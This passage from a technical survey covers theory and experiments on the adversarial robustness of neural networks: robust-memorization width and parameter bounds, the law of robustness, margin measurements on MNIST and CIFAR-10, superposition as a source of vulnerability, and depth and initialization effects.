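### How the required width grows with the number of points

The bound of Kim and colleagues stops growing once n exceeds d + 1. But more training points also mean more pairs of balls that a projection has to keep apart. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, study how this affects the necessary width, and prove bounds in both directions. They write σ for the radius and δ for the full separation, so ρ = 2σ/δ. For ℓ2 and a network of width m smaller than d, their results become:

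- If ρ ≤ 0.15 · √((m − 6)/d) · n^(−2/(m−6)) and m is at least 7, some network of width m robustly memorizes any data set of n points.
- If ρ > 4832 · n^(−2/m), some data set of n points defeats every network of width m, whatever its depth.

The number 4832 is twice the constant 2416 in the paper, because ρ is twice σ/δ.

Egosi and colleagues prove the possibility result by choosing a projection at random. For each pair of points with different labels, they bound the probability that the projection shrinks the difference between the two balls almost to zero. There are fewer than n² pairs, so if each probability is below 1/n², some projection works for all of them. The probability of a bad projection falls exponentially as the number of directions grows, so a width proportional to log n is enough when ρ is small.

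The impossibility proof places two concentric spheres in a subspace with m + 1 dimensions. One class covers the inner sphere so densely that every point on it is within the perturbation radius of some training point. The other class covers the outer sphere more sparsely. The output of a first layer with m units must be constant along at least one direction in this subspace, and the covering is dense enough that moving in that direction alone connects some pair of balls with different labels. The number of points needed to cover a sphere grows exponentially with its dimension, so n points can rule out only widths up to about log n.

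The two results have the same dependence on n, but their constants are very different. The impossibility bound applies only if 4832 · n^(−2/m) is below 1. For n = 60,000, this is true for widths 1 and 2 but not for width 3. Ruling out a width of 10 at any ρ would take more than 2.6 × 10¹⁸ data points. At ρ = 0.5, the number of points has to grow about a hundredfold to raise the bound on width by one. The theorem therefore describes how the required width grows as data sets become enormous, but gives almost no information about the width needed for a data set the size of MNIST.

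The table compares the ℓ2 results for n = 60,000 and d = 784.

| Width m | Always possible for ρ up to (Egosi and colleagues) | Fails on some data for ρ above (Egosi and colleagues) | Fails on some data for ρ above (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.0000013 | 0.036 |
| 2 | – | 0.081 | 0.051 |
| 7 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | – | 0.094 |
| 16 | 0.0019 | – | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.042 | – | 0.36 |
| 789 | 0.15 | – | – |
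| 790 | any ρ below 1 | – | – |

At this size, the bound of Egosi and colleagues is stronger than the other only at width 1. At width 100, suitable weights always exist up to ρ = 0.042 and sometimes do not exist above ρ = 0.36. The results do not settle what happens between those values. The sudden change between widths 789 and 790 comes from a switch between two constructions, so the true limit probably rises more smoothly.

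Egosi and colleagues left open whether the achievable radius has to shrink as the input dimension grows. Kim and colleagues' bound implies that it does when n is larger than d, because a first layer of fixed width m cannot guarantee a radius above ρ = √(m/d). They also construct networks whose width is within logarithmic factors of this bound, but those factors matter for small inputs. In a version of the proof that counts only nonzero parameters, the projection keeps at least 600 · ln n directions, which is about 6,600 for 60,000 points, while MNIST images have only 784 dimensions.

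### Networks built by formula

The networks in these proofs come from explicit formulas, without any training. Yu and colleagues give a simple example for ℓ∞. For each training input xᵢ with a positive label yᵢ, they define

Eᵢ(x) = yᵢ · (1 − excess / (separation − 2ε)),

where the excess is the total amount by which the pixels of x differ from those of xᵢ by more than ε. Inside the ball around xᵢ, no pixel differs by more than ε, so Eᵢ equals yᵢ. Any point in the ball of a training input with another label has at least one pixel that differs from xᵢ by the separation minus ε or more. The excess is then at least the separation minus 2ε, and Eᵢ is zero or negative. The largest of all the Eᵢ is therefore the correct label everywhere in every ball.

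A ReLU network can compute each excess with two units per pixel, and it can keep a running maximum because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). It handles the training inputs one after another, so it also needs units that carry the original pixels forward. The resulting network has width 3d + 1 and 2n hidden layers. For MNIST, the width is 2,353, and there are 120,000 hidden layers and about 565 million nonzero parameters. Some weights grow in proportion to 1/(separation − 2ε), which increases without bound as ρ approaches 1. Yu and colleagues also describe a network for two classes that keeps the weights moderate and has the smallest Lipschitz constant possible for the data, but it needs somewhat more parameters.

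The construction of Egosi and colleagues for ℓ2 works in a similar way. It adds up one function per training point, each equal to the point's label inside its ball and zero in any ball with another label. It processes one coordinate at a time, so it needs only d + 6 units per layer. For networks of a smaller width m, they first project the data to m − 6 directions. The depth is then of order n · m · log m, which is tens of millions of layers for n = 60,000 points and m = 100.

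The widths of these constructions therefore do not show what a shallow network can do. Yu and colleagues prove that one hidden layer can robustly memorize any data set if it is wide enough, but that n units are not always enough when there are at least five classes and more than nine points. For plain memorization, n hidden units are always enough.

### How many parameters robustness costs

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, constructed robust memorizers with about n · d parameters for two classes and ρ below ½. They also proved that at least about √(nd) parameters are necessary when ρ is close to 1. Kim and colleagues extended this work to every ρ between 0 and 1. They count all entries of the weight matrices, including zeros. Their upper bounds for ℓ2, without constants, logarithmic factors and an extra term for the input layer,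 are:

| Range of ρ | For n = 60,000 and d = 784 | Parameters that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5n√d) | up to 0.00000012 | √n |
| up to 1/(5√d) | up to 0.007 | n · d^(1/4) · √ρ |
| up to 1 | up to 1 | n · d² · ρ⁴ |

In the first range, a network that memorizes the data robustly needs to be barely larger than one that only memorizes it. The construction projects the data to about log n directions and divides that space into a grid of numbered cells. It shifts the grid so that every ball lies inside a single cell, and no cell contains balls with different labels. The rest of the network uses the method of Vardi and colleagues to memorize the label for each cell number. The cell number jumps at the walls between cells, but a ReLU network is continuous, so the network makes mistakes in thin bands along the walls. All n balls must avoid these bands, so each ball has to be tiny, and a ρ of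 about one in eight million is useless in practice.

In the middle range, some balls cross the walls, and the network may be wrong on a small share of their volume. Kim and colleagues can make this share as small as they like, but not zero. This is a serious limitation because an attacker can still use the points where the network is wrong. The errors disappear if the network can also use threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1. With ReLU alone, Egosi and colleagues' construction avoids the errors in this range with about n parameters.

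For the lower bound, Kim and colleagues combine the minimum width of the first layer with an argument from the VC dimension. The argument shows that fitting a few large balls forces the network to label many more points correctly:

1. Choose a whole number k no larger than 1/(1 − ρ²) or d. For ρ = 0.87, for example, k can be 4.
2. Take the k points e₁, …, e_k, where eⱼ has a 1 in coordinate j and zeros elsewhere, and give each one an arbitrary label, + or −.
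3. Place a training point c whose first k coordinates are +1 or −1, matching those labels, and give it the label +. Place a second training point at −c with the label −.
4. The two training points are 2√k apart, so each ball has a radius of ρ√k, which is at least √(k − 1).
5. Each eⱼ with the label + is exactly √(k − 1) from c, and each eⱼ with the label − is exactly √(k − 1) from −c. Every eⱼ therefore lies in the correct ball or on its edge, and the network must give it the chosen label.

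Two training points thus determine k arbitrary labels, and n/2 such pairs, placed far apart, determine nk/2. The VC dimension must be at least nk/2, so the number of parameters must be at least of order √(n/(1 − ρ²)). This bound rises from √n at small ρ to √(nd) near ρ = 1, which is the largest bound the argument can give.

For MNIST-sized data, √(nd) is about 6,900, far less than the roughly 615,000 parameters in a first layer of 784 units. Near ρ = 1, the VC argument gives the larger bound only when n exceeds about d³, which is 482 million points for d = 784.

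At ρ = 0.5, the first layer needs at least 153,860 parameters, while the upper bound n · d² · ρ⁴ is about 2.3 billion. These differ by a factor of about 15,000 even before including the omitted constants, so the number of parameters needed for robustness at practical radii is unknown. Counting only nonzero parameters lowers the upper formula to n · d · ρ², or about 12 million. It also removes most of the lower bound, leaving only the VC argument, because a wide first layer could consist mainly of zeros. The law of robustness is a separate result that relates a network's parameter count to how smoothly it can fit noisy data.

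### Ordinary data, new inputs and training

All of the lower bounds are for the worst data set with a given n, d and ρ, and other data can be much easier to fit robustly. Suppose that one pixel is always 0 in one class and 1 in the other, and that the closest pair of images with different labels differs only in that pixel. A single unit that uses only this pixel is then robust for every ρ below 1, even in ℓ∞ with 784 pixels. Real images are probably between this case and the worst case. Many pixels near the edge of MNIST images are black in every training image, and a network can ignore them because leaving them out does not bring any two training images closer together. Nobody has shown that MNIST itself needs 196 first-layer units at ρ = 0.5.

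The upper bounds hold for every data set, but they guarantee robustness only around the training inputs. The networks of Egosi and colleagues output zero at any point far enough from all the training balls, so they can fit the training set perfectly and still fail on new images. Li and colleagues show that robustness on new inputs can require a much larger network. For some well-separated data, a moderately large network is enough for high robust accuracy on the training set, but a gap remains between training and test performance unless the size of the network is exponential in d. If the data lie on a surface of much lower dimension k, a size exponential in k is enough.

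Suitable weights may also be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer of two units can robustly memorize a given data set at a given radius. Their own construction takes polynomial time but produces much larger networks. Gradient descent has a further difficulty because the ordinary training loss measures how well the network fits the points, not the balls around them. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) argues that if the balls are much harder to fit than the points, training will favor simple features that are not robust. Egosi and colleagues leave open whether networks trained with standard methods can robustly memorize data at a width proportional to log n.

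## Width and parameter count in ordinarily trained networks

The lower bounds on robust memorization come from worst-case data sets, but the law of robustness gives a similar result for typical data. If the labels contain noise, a network with too few parameters cannot fit them with a small Lipschitz constant, whatever weights training finds. The Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change of input.

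### The conjecture for one hidden layer

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, considered n random points on a sphere of radius 1, each with a random label of +1 or −1. They conjectured that, with high probability, any network with one hidden layer of m units that fits these labels has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of at least

c · √(n/m),

where c is a fixed positive number. The weights can be as large as one likes.

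About n/d units are enough to fit the labels if smoothness does not matter. At that size, the conjectured bound is about √d. Reducing it to a constant takes about n units, or one per data point. With n = 60,000 and d = 784, and ignoring constants, the layer would have to grow from 77 units to 60,000 to make the network 28 times smoother.

One hidden unit per data point is enough to fit the data smoothly. The unit 10 · ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) outputs 1 at the data point xᵢ and 0 wherever xᵢ·x is below 0.9. Random points in high dimension are nearly perpendicular, so no two of these units are active at the same point. A network that adds them up, with the labels as output weights, fits every data point and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 on the sphere. If the conjecture is true, no smooth network that fits the data can be much smaller.

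Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj also trained networks on random data of increasing dimension d. The largest gradient they found stayed roughly constant as d grew when the networks had n units, but grew roughly in proportion to √d when they had 10n/d units. This agrees with the conjecture, although the largest gradient at a sample of points is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) settled the conjecture for networks with bounded weights. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved it for ReLU networks without that restriction, up to a logarithmic factor. A ReLU unit creates a kink, an abrupt change in the function's slope, along a flat surface. Kinks on different surfaces cannot cancel, because most points of one surface lie on no other. A function whose slope never exceeds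 L therefore has no kink larger than 2L. This limits how many different functions the network can compute, however large its weights. The bound depends only on the number of distinct surfaces, so duplicate units do not help. For activation functions without kinks, such as tanh, Shmalo's results cover only very narrow networks.

### The general theorem

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a version for almost any kind of model with P parameters, including deep networks. If the model fits noisy labels with a mean squared error clearly below the noise level, its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is, with high probability, at least of order

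√(nd/P),

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how far below the noise level the error is. A network with one hidden layer has P ≈ md, which turns the formula into the √(n/m) of the conjecture.

The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy *isoperimetry*, meaning that smooth functions of a random input are nearly constant. More exactly, if f has Lipschitz constant L, then f(x) differs from its average by t or more with probability at most

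2 · exp(−dt² / 2cL²),

where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere have this property, as do normal distributions with suitable scaling. With d = 784 and c = 1, a function with L = 1 is within 0.2 of its average on all but about three inputs in ten million. If L is 28, the formula allows the function to vary by 1 or more on any share of the inputs.

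The proof is easiest to follow for a perfect fit to random labels of +1 and −1, leaving out constants:

1. Take one fixed function f with Lipschitz constant L. To fit the data, it must equal +1 at about half of the points and −1 at the others.
2. The average of f is at least 1 away from one of these two values. By isoperimetry, f takes that value on a share of the inputs no larger than exp(−d/L²).
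3. About n/2 independent data points need that value, so f fits them all with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).
4. A network with P weights of limited size can compute only about e^P noticeably different functions, because rounding the weights slightly hardly changes the output. The probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(P − nd/L²).
5. This is tiny unless P is at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/P).

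The argument depends on noise in the labels. If one pixel determined every label, a single unit could fit any number of images smoothly. The argument also requires a limit on the size of the weights, since Bubeck and Sellke construct networks with two hidden layers and very large weights for which the law fails. Compressing a large network afterwards does not avoid the bound, because if only s of the P weights are nonzero, s replaces P in the bound, up to a logarithmic factor.

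Depth weakens the general form of the bound, which multiplies P by the number of layers. This factor nearly disappears if the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants stays moderate, and Bubeck and Sellke know of no example in which depth really avoids the law.

Other papers relax the assumption that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) covers any distribution on a bounded region and proves a bound of order √(n/P), which is weaker than the original by a factor of √d. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) keeps the stronger bound for some distributions that vary more than isoperimetry allows, under an extra condition on the model's capacity. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), Das and colleagues have extended the original theorem from squared error to common classification losses.

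### What the law asks of a network on MNIST

On MNIST, nd is about 47 million (60,000 × 784), and √(nd/P) is about 24 for the 784-100-10 network. A network with one hidden layer would need about 59,000 units, nearly one per image, to reach P = nd. The bound of Wu and colleagues requires only about 60,000 parameters, which the 100-unit network already exceeds. The number of parameters the law requires therefore depends heavily on whether handwritten digits satisfy isoperimetry, and in how many dimensions.

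Bubeck and Sellke expect the relevant dimension to be much smaller than 784, because images of digits vary in far fewer ways than 784 independent pixels could. They take it to be between 15 and 150 and estimate that a smooth network needs between one and ten million parameters. They compare this with an earlier experiment on adversarially trained MNIST networks, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million.

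They call the comparison "highly speculative", and it is a weak test of the theorem. The estimate spans a factor of ten, and the noise level in MNIST labels is a guess. The experiment also measured robust accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations on new images, whereas the theorem concerns training error and an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant.

### Why the Lipschitz constant says little about a classifier

Rescaling a network's output weights changes its Lipschitz constant but not its decision boundary. The law prevents arbitrary rescaling by requiring outputs close to +1 or −1, but a classifier only has to give the right class the highest score or, with two classes, output the right sign.

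Even with the scale fixed, the Lipschitz constant measures the score's steepest slope anywhere in the input space, and a steep slope at the boundary does not reduce robustness if the data are far from it. Suppose the input is a single number, with one class at 0 and the other at 1. The score tanh(100(x − ½)) has a Lipschitz constant of 100, which guarantees a margin of only 0.01, but the actual margin is ½, the largest possible. A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant therefore limits the robustness that the constant can guarantee, but does not show that the data lie close to the boundary.

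Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with the average margin in ℓ2. They consider a finite set F of classifiers, each of which has at least a certain error rate on new data, and inputs that satisfy isoperimetry. If one of these classifiers has a training error clearly below that rate, its average margin is, with high probability, at most of order

√(log|F| / nd),

apart from a small term that shrinks as d grows. Since log|F| is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, an average margin that does not shrink with dimension requires P to be about nd.

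The proof uses the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving an input changes its signed distance by at most the distance moved, so this function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 however the network scales its scores. Its average absolute value is the average margin. The isoperimetry argument then applies to this function instead of the scores.

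A network stored with 32-bit weights is one of at most 2^(32P) possible networks, so log|F| is at most about 22P and the theorem covers it. Weights that can take any value are harder to handle because nearby weights need not give similar classifiers. For example, in the classifier sign(w · tanh(x)), moving w from just above zero to just below it reverses every prediction. For such weights, von Berg and colleagues give an upper bound on the average gap between the top two scores, divided by the Lipschitz constant of the scores. Rescaling the output does not affect this ratio. But the ratio is a lower bound on the average margin, so an upper bound on the ratio does not limit the average margin.

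### Margins of wider networks in experiments

Von Berg and colleagues trained MLPs with four or eight hidden layers of width 128, 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The networks used ReLU and batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each layer's units during training. They trained each configuration with five random seeds, using no attacked images, until the network classified at least 99% of its training images correctly.

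To estimate the margins, they ran several ℓ2 attacks on each test image, including PGD and DeepFool. DeepFool repeatedly steps toward the boundary of a linear approximation of the network. They allowed radii from 0.01 to 2.0 and recorded the size of the smallest change that altered the prediction, or 2.0 if every attack failed. Attacks succeeded on more than 90% of the images.

On CIFAR-10, the average distance rose with width at both depths and then levelled off. The eight-layer networks of width 128 are missing from this comparison because they had not reached 99% training accuracy after 400 epochs (passes through the training data). On MNIST, the average rose steadily with width in the four-layer networks, but in the eight-layer networks it first fell.

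Von Berg and colleagues attribute the dip to training time. The narrowest eight-layer networks needed up to seven epochs to reach 99%, while the widest needed only two. The usual loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow, even after the predictions are correct, so longer training can increase the margins. When the researchers trained every width for seven epochs, the dip disappeared and the average distance rose with width across the whole range. When they kept the original stopping rule but extended the widths to 16,384, the average again rose with width among the wider networks, which needed similar numbers of epochs.

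However, training all networks for the same number of epochs favors wide ones. The narrowest networks had only just reached 99% by the seventh epoch, while the widest had reached it five epochs earlier. The extended run is better evidence for an effect of width, because its wide networks had similar training times and training accuracy. Training time is also a poor explanation for the CIFAR-10 results if narrow networks took longer there too, since the extra epochs should have increased their margins.

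Average distances also grew with size in MNIST networks whose units output only 0 or 1 and in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, so the pattern does not depend on ReLU or full connectivity. It does seem to depend on the data. Von Berg and colleagues trained four-layer MLPs on a simple two-class task with normally distributed inputs. At low input variance, margins rose with width and levelled off, as on the image sets. At higher variance, they rose and fell irregularly and then shrank in the widest networks. Higher variance weakens isoperimetry, which may explain the change, but the labels in this task had no noise, so the law does not strictly apply.

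### Whether the networks reach P = nd

The parameter counts below are calculated from the widths and depths. They leave out batch normalization, which adds very few parameters. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 input values each, so nd is about 154 million.

| Data | Hidden layers | Widths | Parameters P | P as a share of nd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 128 to 2,048 | 0.15 to 14.2 million | 0.3% to 30% |
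| MNIST | 8 | 128 to 2,048 | 0.22 to 31.0 million | 0.5% to 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 128 to 2,048 | 0.44 to 18.9 million | 0.3% to 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 256 to 2,048 | 1.2 to 35.7 million | 0.8% to 23% |

None of these networks reaches P = nd. On MNIST, an eight-layer network reaches it at a width of about 2,500, which only the extended run exceeds. At width 16,384, that network has about 1.9 billion parameters, or 40 times nd. If d is instead taken to be an effective dimension of 15 to 150, nd for MNIST would be between 0.9 and 9 million, and the widest networks at both depths would exceed it.

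The law sets an upper bound on the average margin that grows with √P. For the four-layer MNIST networks, this bound rises almost tenfold between widths 128 and 2,048. A measured rise in the average margin is compatible with the law, but it could also occur if no such law held and wider networks simply trained better. A small network with an average margin above the bound would be evidence against the law, but no distance measured in these experiments could show this because the theorem does not specify its constants.

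The levelling off needs a separate explanation, because on CIFAR-10 it happens while P is still far below nd and the ceiling is still rising. Von Berg and colleagues suggest that the margins stop growing as the networks approach the best classifier an MLP can implement for this task. That is plausible, but it would mean something other than the parameter count limits the margin there.

The experiments do support the narrower finding that, under ordinary training on these two image sets, attacks on average have to move an image farther to change a wider MLP's prediction. It is less clear how far this carries over to robust accuracy, because von Berg and colleagues' average margin includes inputs the network misclassifies, and test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%.

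The distances are also uncertain because they come from attacks. A successful attack gives an upper bound on the margin. Von Berg and colleagues call their values conservative lower bounds because they recorded 2.0 whenever every attack failed, but the average includes both kinds of value and could be too high or too low. Failures were most common on the largest networks, which could mean that those networks have larger margins or that the attacks work less well on them.

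### Superposition: more features than units

Width may also affect robustness because a narrow layer can have too few units to give each feature its own. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network uses, such as a horizontal stroke at the top of a digit. A layer with more features than units can still represent each feature as a direction in the space of unit activations, but these directions cannot all be perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues described this arrangement, known as *superposition*, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) and suggested that it makes networks vulnerable to attack.

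Three features in two units are enough to show why. Give them directions of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees, so that any two have an inner product of −½. Reading out the first feature then gives

a₁ − ½a₂ − ½a₃,

where a₁, a₂ and a₃ are the strengths of the features. If only one feature is active at a time, the other two readouts are negative, and a ReLU removes the error. But an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of r can lower features 2 and 3 by 0.71r each. This raises the readout of feature 1 by 0.71r, although feature 1 itself has not changed. With three units and perpendicular directions, the same attack would have no effect on that readout.

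An attacker can change a feature's readout more when more features share the same units. If k feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m units, an attacker with a perturbation budget of r can change one feature's readout by r · √(k/m − 1) without changing the feature itself. For 100 features in 20 units, that is 2r.

### Tests in toy networks

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units and then reconstruct it. When most features are zero most of the time, they rarely interfere with each other, and the network stores more of them. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that vulnerability to input changes of one tenth the average input norm more than tripled as superposition formed.

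Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated the experiment with 100 features, 20 hidden units and 30 levels of sparsity. With the original attack, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features stored per unit was about 0.99. A stronger gradient attack gave the same trend, except for a dip where the network stored features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Vulnerability therefore depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the amount of superposition.

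The experiment changes superposition only indirectly, by making the inputs sparser, which also changes the data on which the researchers measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make the network look more robust. A network that stores more features might also be easier to attack simply because it has more features to exploit. The task is reconstruction, so "vulnerability" here means a larger error in the output, not a wrong label.

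Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested classification instead. Each of k classes has its own group of input numbers, and the correct label is the class whose numbers have the largest sum. The network is linear and passes all its input through a layer of m units. Because the labeling rule is known, they could compute the true label of every perturbed input.

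The best attack from class j to class l moves the input exactly in the direction Wᵀ(w_l − wⱼ), where W is the matrix into the narrow layer and wⱼ and w_l are the vectors that read out the two classes. PGD found nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

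They also varied the number of classes per unit at two widths. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at a radius of 0.2.

| Width | 1 class per unit | 2 classes per unit | 3 classes per unit | 4 classes per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| 5 units | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Adding classes makes the task harder even without superposition, so the decline along each row is not all due to crowding. The results with one class per unit give a rough idea of how much of it is. Robust accuracy falls by 6.7 percentage points from two classes in two units to five classes in five units, but by 22.9 points from two classes to four without adding a unit. Width also makes a large difference when the number of classes is similar. Robust accuracy is 11.1% with eight classes in two units and 87.2% with ten classes in five units.

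### How far the account reaches

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformer image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. On CIFAR-10, they measured how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlap between class directions. The correlation was 0.89 with two units in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Clean accuracy fell from 89.3% with ten units to 58.7% with two, but similar trends in overlap appeared in another architecture whose accuracy fell less.

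*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that the attack formula alone does not establish that superposition causes the vulnerability. In the image classifiers, the evidence is a correlation with overlap in the output layer, and the researchers did not identify features in earlier layers. Gorton and Lewis face a similar limit because they had no way to change superposition directly in a real image classifier. They instead measured it indirectly, using the error of a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into separate features. This error was lower for adversarially trained classifiers, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as a sign of less superposition.

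*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) finds that adversarial training can increase the number of features a network represents when the task is simple relative to the network's capacity, but reduces it when the task is demanding. This complicates the view that superposition causes vulnerability, because adversarial training should then always reduce superposition.

Gorton and Lewis consider superposition a possible primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues make the weaker claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to cause them, and the other evidence on small networks supports this claim. A linear classifier with two classes and 784 weights of ±1 has a small ℓ∞ margin without storing anything in superposition. Networks with random weights have learned no features, and their decision boundaries stay close to the input at any network width.

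The number of units is also an imperfect measure of how many dimensions a network uses, and a wide layer can behave like a narrow one if training uses only a few of its dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, in transformers without a narrow layer. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the 384-unit final representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between attacks and class overlap rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

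Margins rose with width in the MLPs of von Berg and colleagues, but this is not evidence for superposition over the law of robustness, because both suggest that greater width should make networks more robust. Even the narrowest network had 128 units for ten classes, enough to give every class a perpendicular direction in the last hidden layer. If superposition limited the margins, it must have involved features finer than the classes, which the experiments did not measure.

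## Depth and initialization

In a deeper network, a change to the input passes through more layers before it reaches the scores. Each layer can enlarge or shrink the change by a factor that depends mainly on the size of its weights. The effect of depth therefore depends on the initial size of the weights and on how much training changes them.

### How a perturbation passes through the layers

If a perturbation is too small to switch any unit on or off, applying ReLU amounts to multiplying by a diagonal matrix D, with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. A network with L weight matrices, and so L − 1 hidden layers, therefore has the gradient

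∇f(x) = W_L · D_{L−1} · W_{L−1} · … · D₁ · W₁.

In the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the rows of W₁ are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and W₂ is (1, −1). At (2, 1) both units are on, and the product is (0, 2). At (1, 2) the second unit is off, and the product is (1, 1).

A layer's effect on a perturbation is easy to estimate when its weights are random. Suppose a ReLU layer has m inputs and m units, with independent weights of mean zero and variance β². On average, the weighted sums multiply the perturbation's squared length by mβ², and the ReLU halves this because about half of the units are off. The layer therefore multiplies the perturbation's length by about √(mβ²/2). He initialization, a standard choice for ReLU networks, sets the variance to 2/m, which makes this factor 1. The older LeCun initialization uses 1/m, which gives about 0.71. A variance of 1.62/m gives a factor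 of 0.9, and 2.42/m gives 1.1.

| Layers passed | Factor 0.71 | Factor 0.9 | Factor 1 | Factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 1 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 1 | 1.61 |
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.59 |
| 50 | 0.00000003 | 0.005 | 1 | 117 |

If each layer multiplies a perturbation by 1.1 instead of 0.9, the perturbation is more than seven times as large after ten layers. The smaller factor does not make the network more robust, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network without biases leaves every margin unchanged. Depth reduces the margin only if the layers enlarge perturbations more than the scores that separate the classes. If each of five layers multiplies perturbations by 1.1 and leaves those scores unchanged, the margin falls to 62% of its original value.

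### Chance and the worst input in random networks

The factor of 1 under He initialization is an average over random weights, and the factor for a narrow layer can differ greatly from it. With normally distributed weights, each layer multiplies a perturbation's squared length by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 5/m. After nine layers, the standard deviation of the squared length is about 3.2 times its mean if each layer has 16 units, and about 0.2 times its mean if each has 1,024.

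Hanin (2018), in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?*, proves that gradient fluctuations at initialization grow exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths. This sum is 0.56 for the nine narrow layers and 0.009 for the nine wide ones. For a fixed depth and total number of hidden units, equal widths minimize the sum. The sum also predicted how many epochs MNIST networks needed to reach 20% accuracy, averaged over 100 runs per architecture. Hanin (2022), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, finds that the depth-to-width ratio plays the same role for a broad range of activation functions. Two narrow networks of the same shape can therefore start with very different gradients, which is one more reason to train several copies when comparing depths.

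The gradient can also be larger at some inputs than at others. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) compares the gradient at one fixed input with the largest gradient anywhere, which equals the Lipschitz constant. In wide enough networks with He-type weights, the size of the gradient at a fixed input does not depend on depth, up to constant factors. If the network has no biases, the Lipschitz constant grows in proportion to √(1 + ln H), where H is the number of hidden layers. This factor is 1 for one layer and about 1.8 for ten.

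For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations, the relevant gradient norms at a typical input and at the worst one differ only by this slowly growing factor. The difference is much larger for ℓ1 perturbations, where the norm is about √(ln d) at a typical input and at least about √d at the worst one. For MNIST's 784 pixels, these values are about 2.6 and 28.

The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant requires a width of at least about d · H⁴ · (1 + ln H)². If the unspecified constant is set to 1, a network on MNIST needs about 36,000 units per layer with two hidden layers and 3.3 million with five. The theorem therefore applies to networks far wider than those in most experiments.

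Training can erase differences that depth makes at initialization. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (2026) measures how far one can move from an image before the linear approximation of a network fails noticeably. In residual networks of depth 8 to 218 on CIFAR-10, this distance varied with depth before training but was nearly constant afterwards. These networks were convolutional, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about applying theorems about random weights to trained MLPs.

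### An average measure of robustness

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, set out to explain why some theorems imply that larger networks are more robust and others imply the opposite. They study fully connected ReLU networks without biases, on inputs of ℓ2 length 1, and define "perturbation stability" as

𝒫(f, ε) = average of ‖∇f(x) · (x − x̂)‖₂,

where x̂ is a random point in the ℓ2 ball of radius ε around x. The average runs over inputs, random points and initial weights. Despite the name, a larger value means that the output is less stable.

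Sutton and colleagues showed that when the boundary is flat, a random direction is far less harmful than the worst one. For a network with one output and 784 inputs, a random step of length ε changes the output on average by about 1/35 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) analyzes an intermediate case, in which the attacker chooses the worst perturbation within a random subspace. If the boundary is flat, an attacker restricted to 100 random directions out of 784 has to move about 2.8 times as far as an unrestricted one.

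When two single-output networks have the same number of inputs, however, the factor of 35 applies to both and cancels out of the comparison. Perturbation stability then ranks them by their average gradient length. This differs from ranking them by robust accuracy in several ways:

- The measure ignores the score. A network with a score of 1 and a gradient of length 1 has a margin of about 1. One with a score of 0.05 and a gradient of length 0.1 has a margin of about 0.5, yet it looks ten times as stable.
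- Labels do not enter the measure, so a constant classifier gets a perfect value of 0.
- An average over inputs can hide a minority with very large gradients, at which an attack would succeed.
- The gradient describes the network only near x, so the measure can miss a boundary that bends toward the input.

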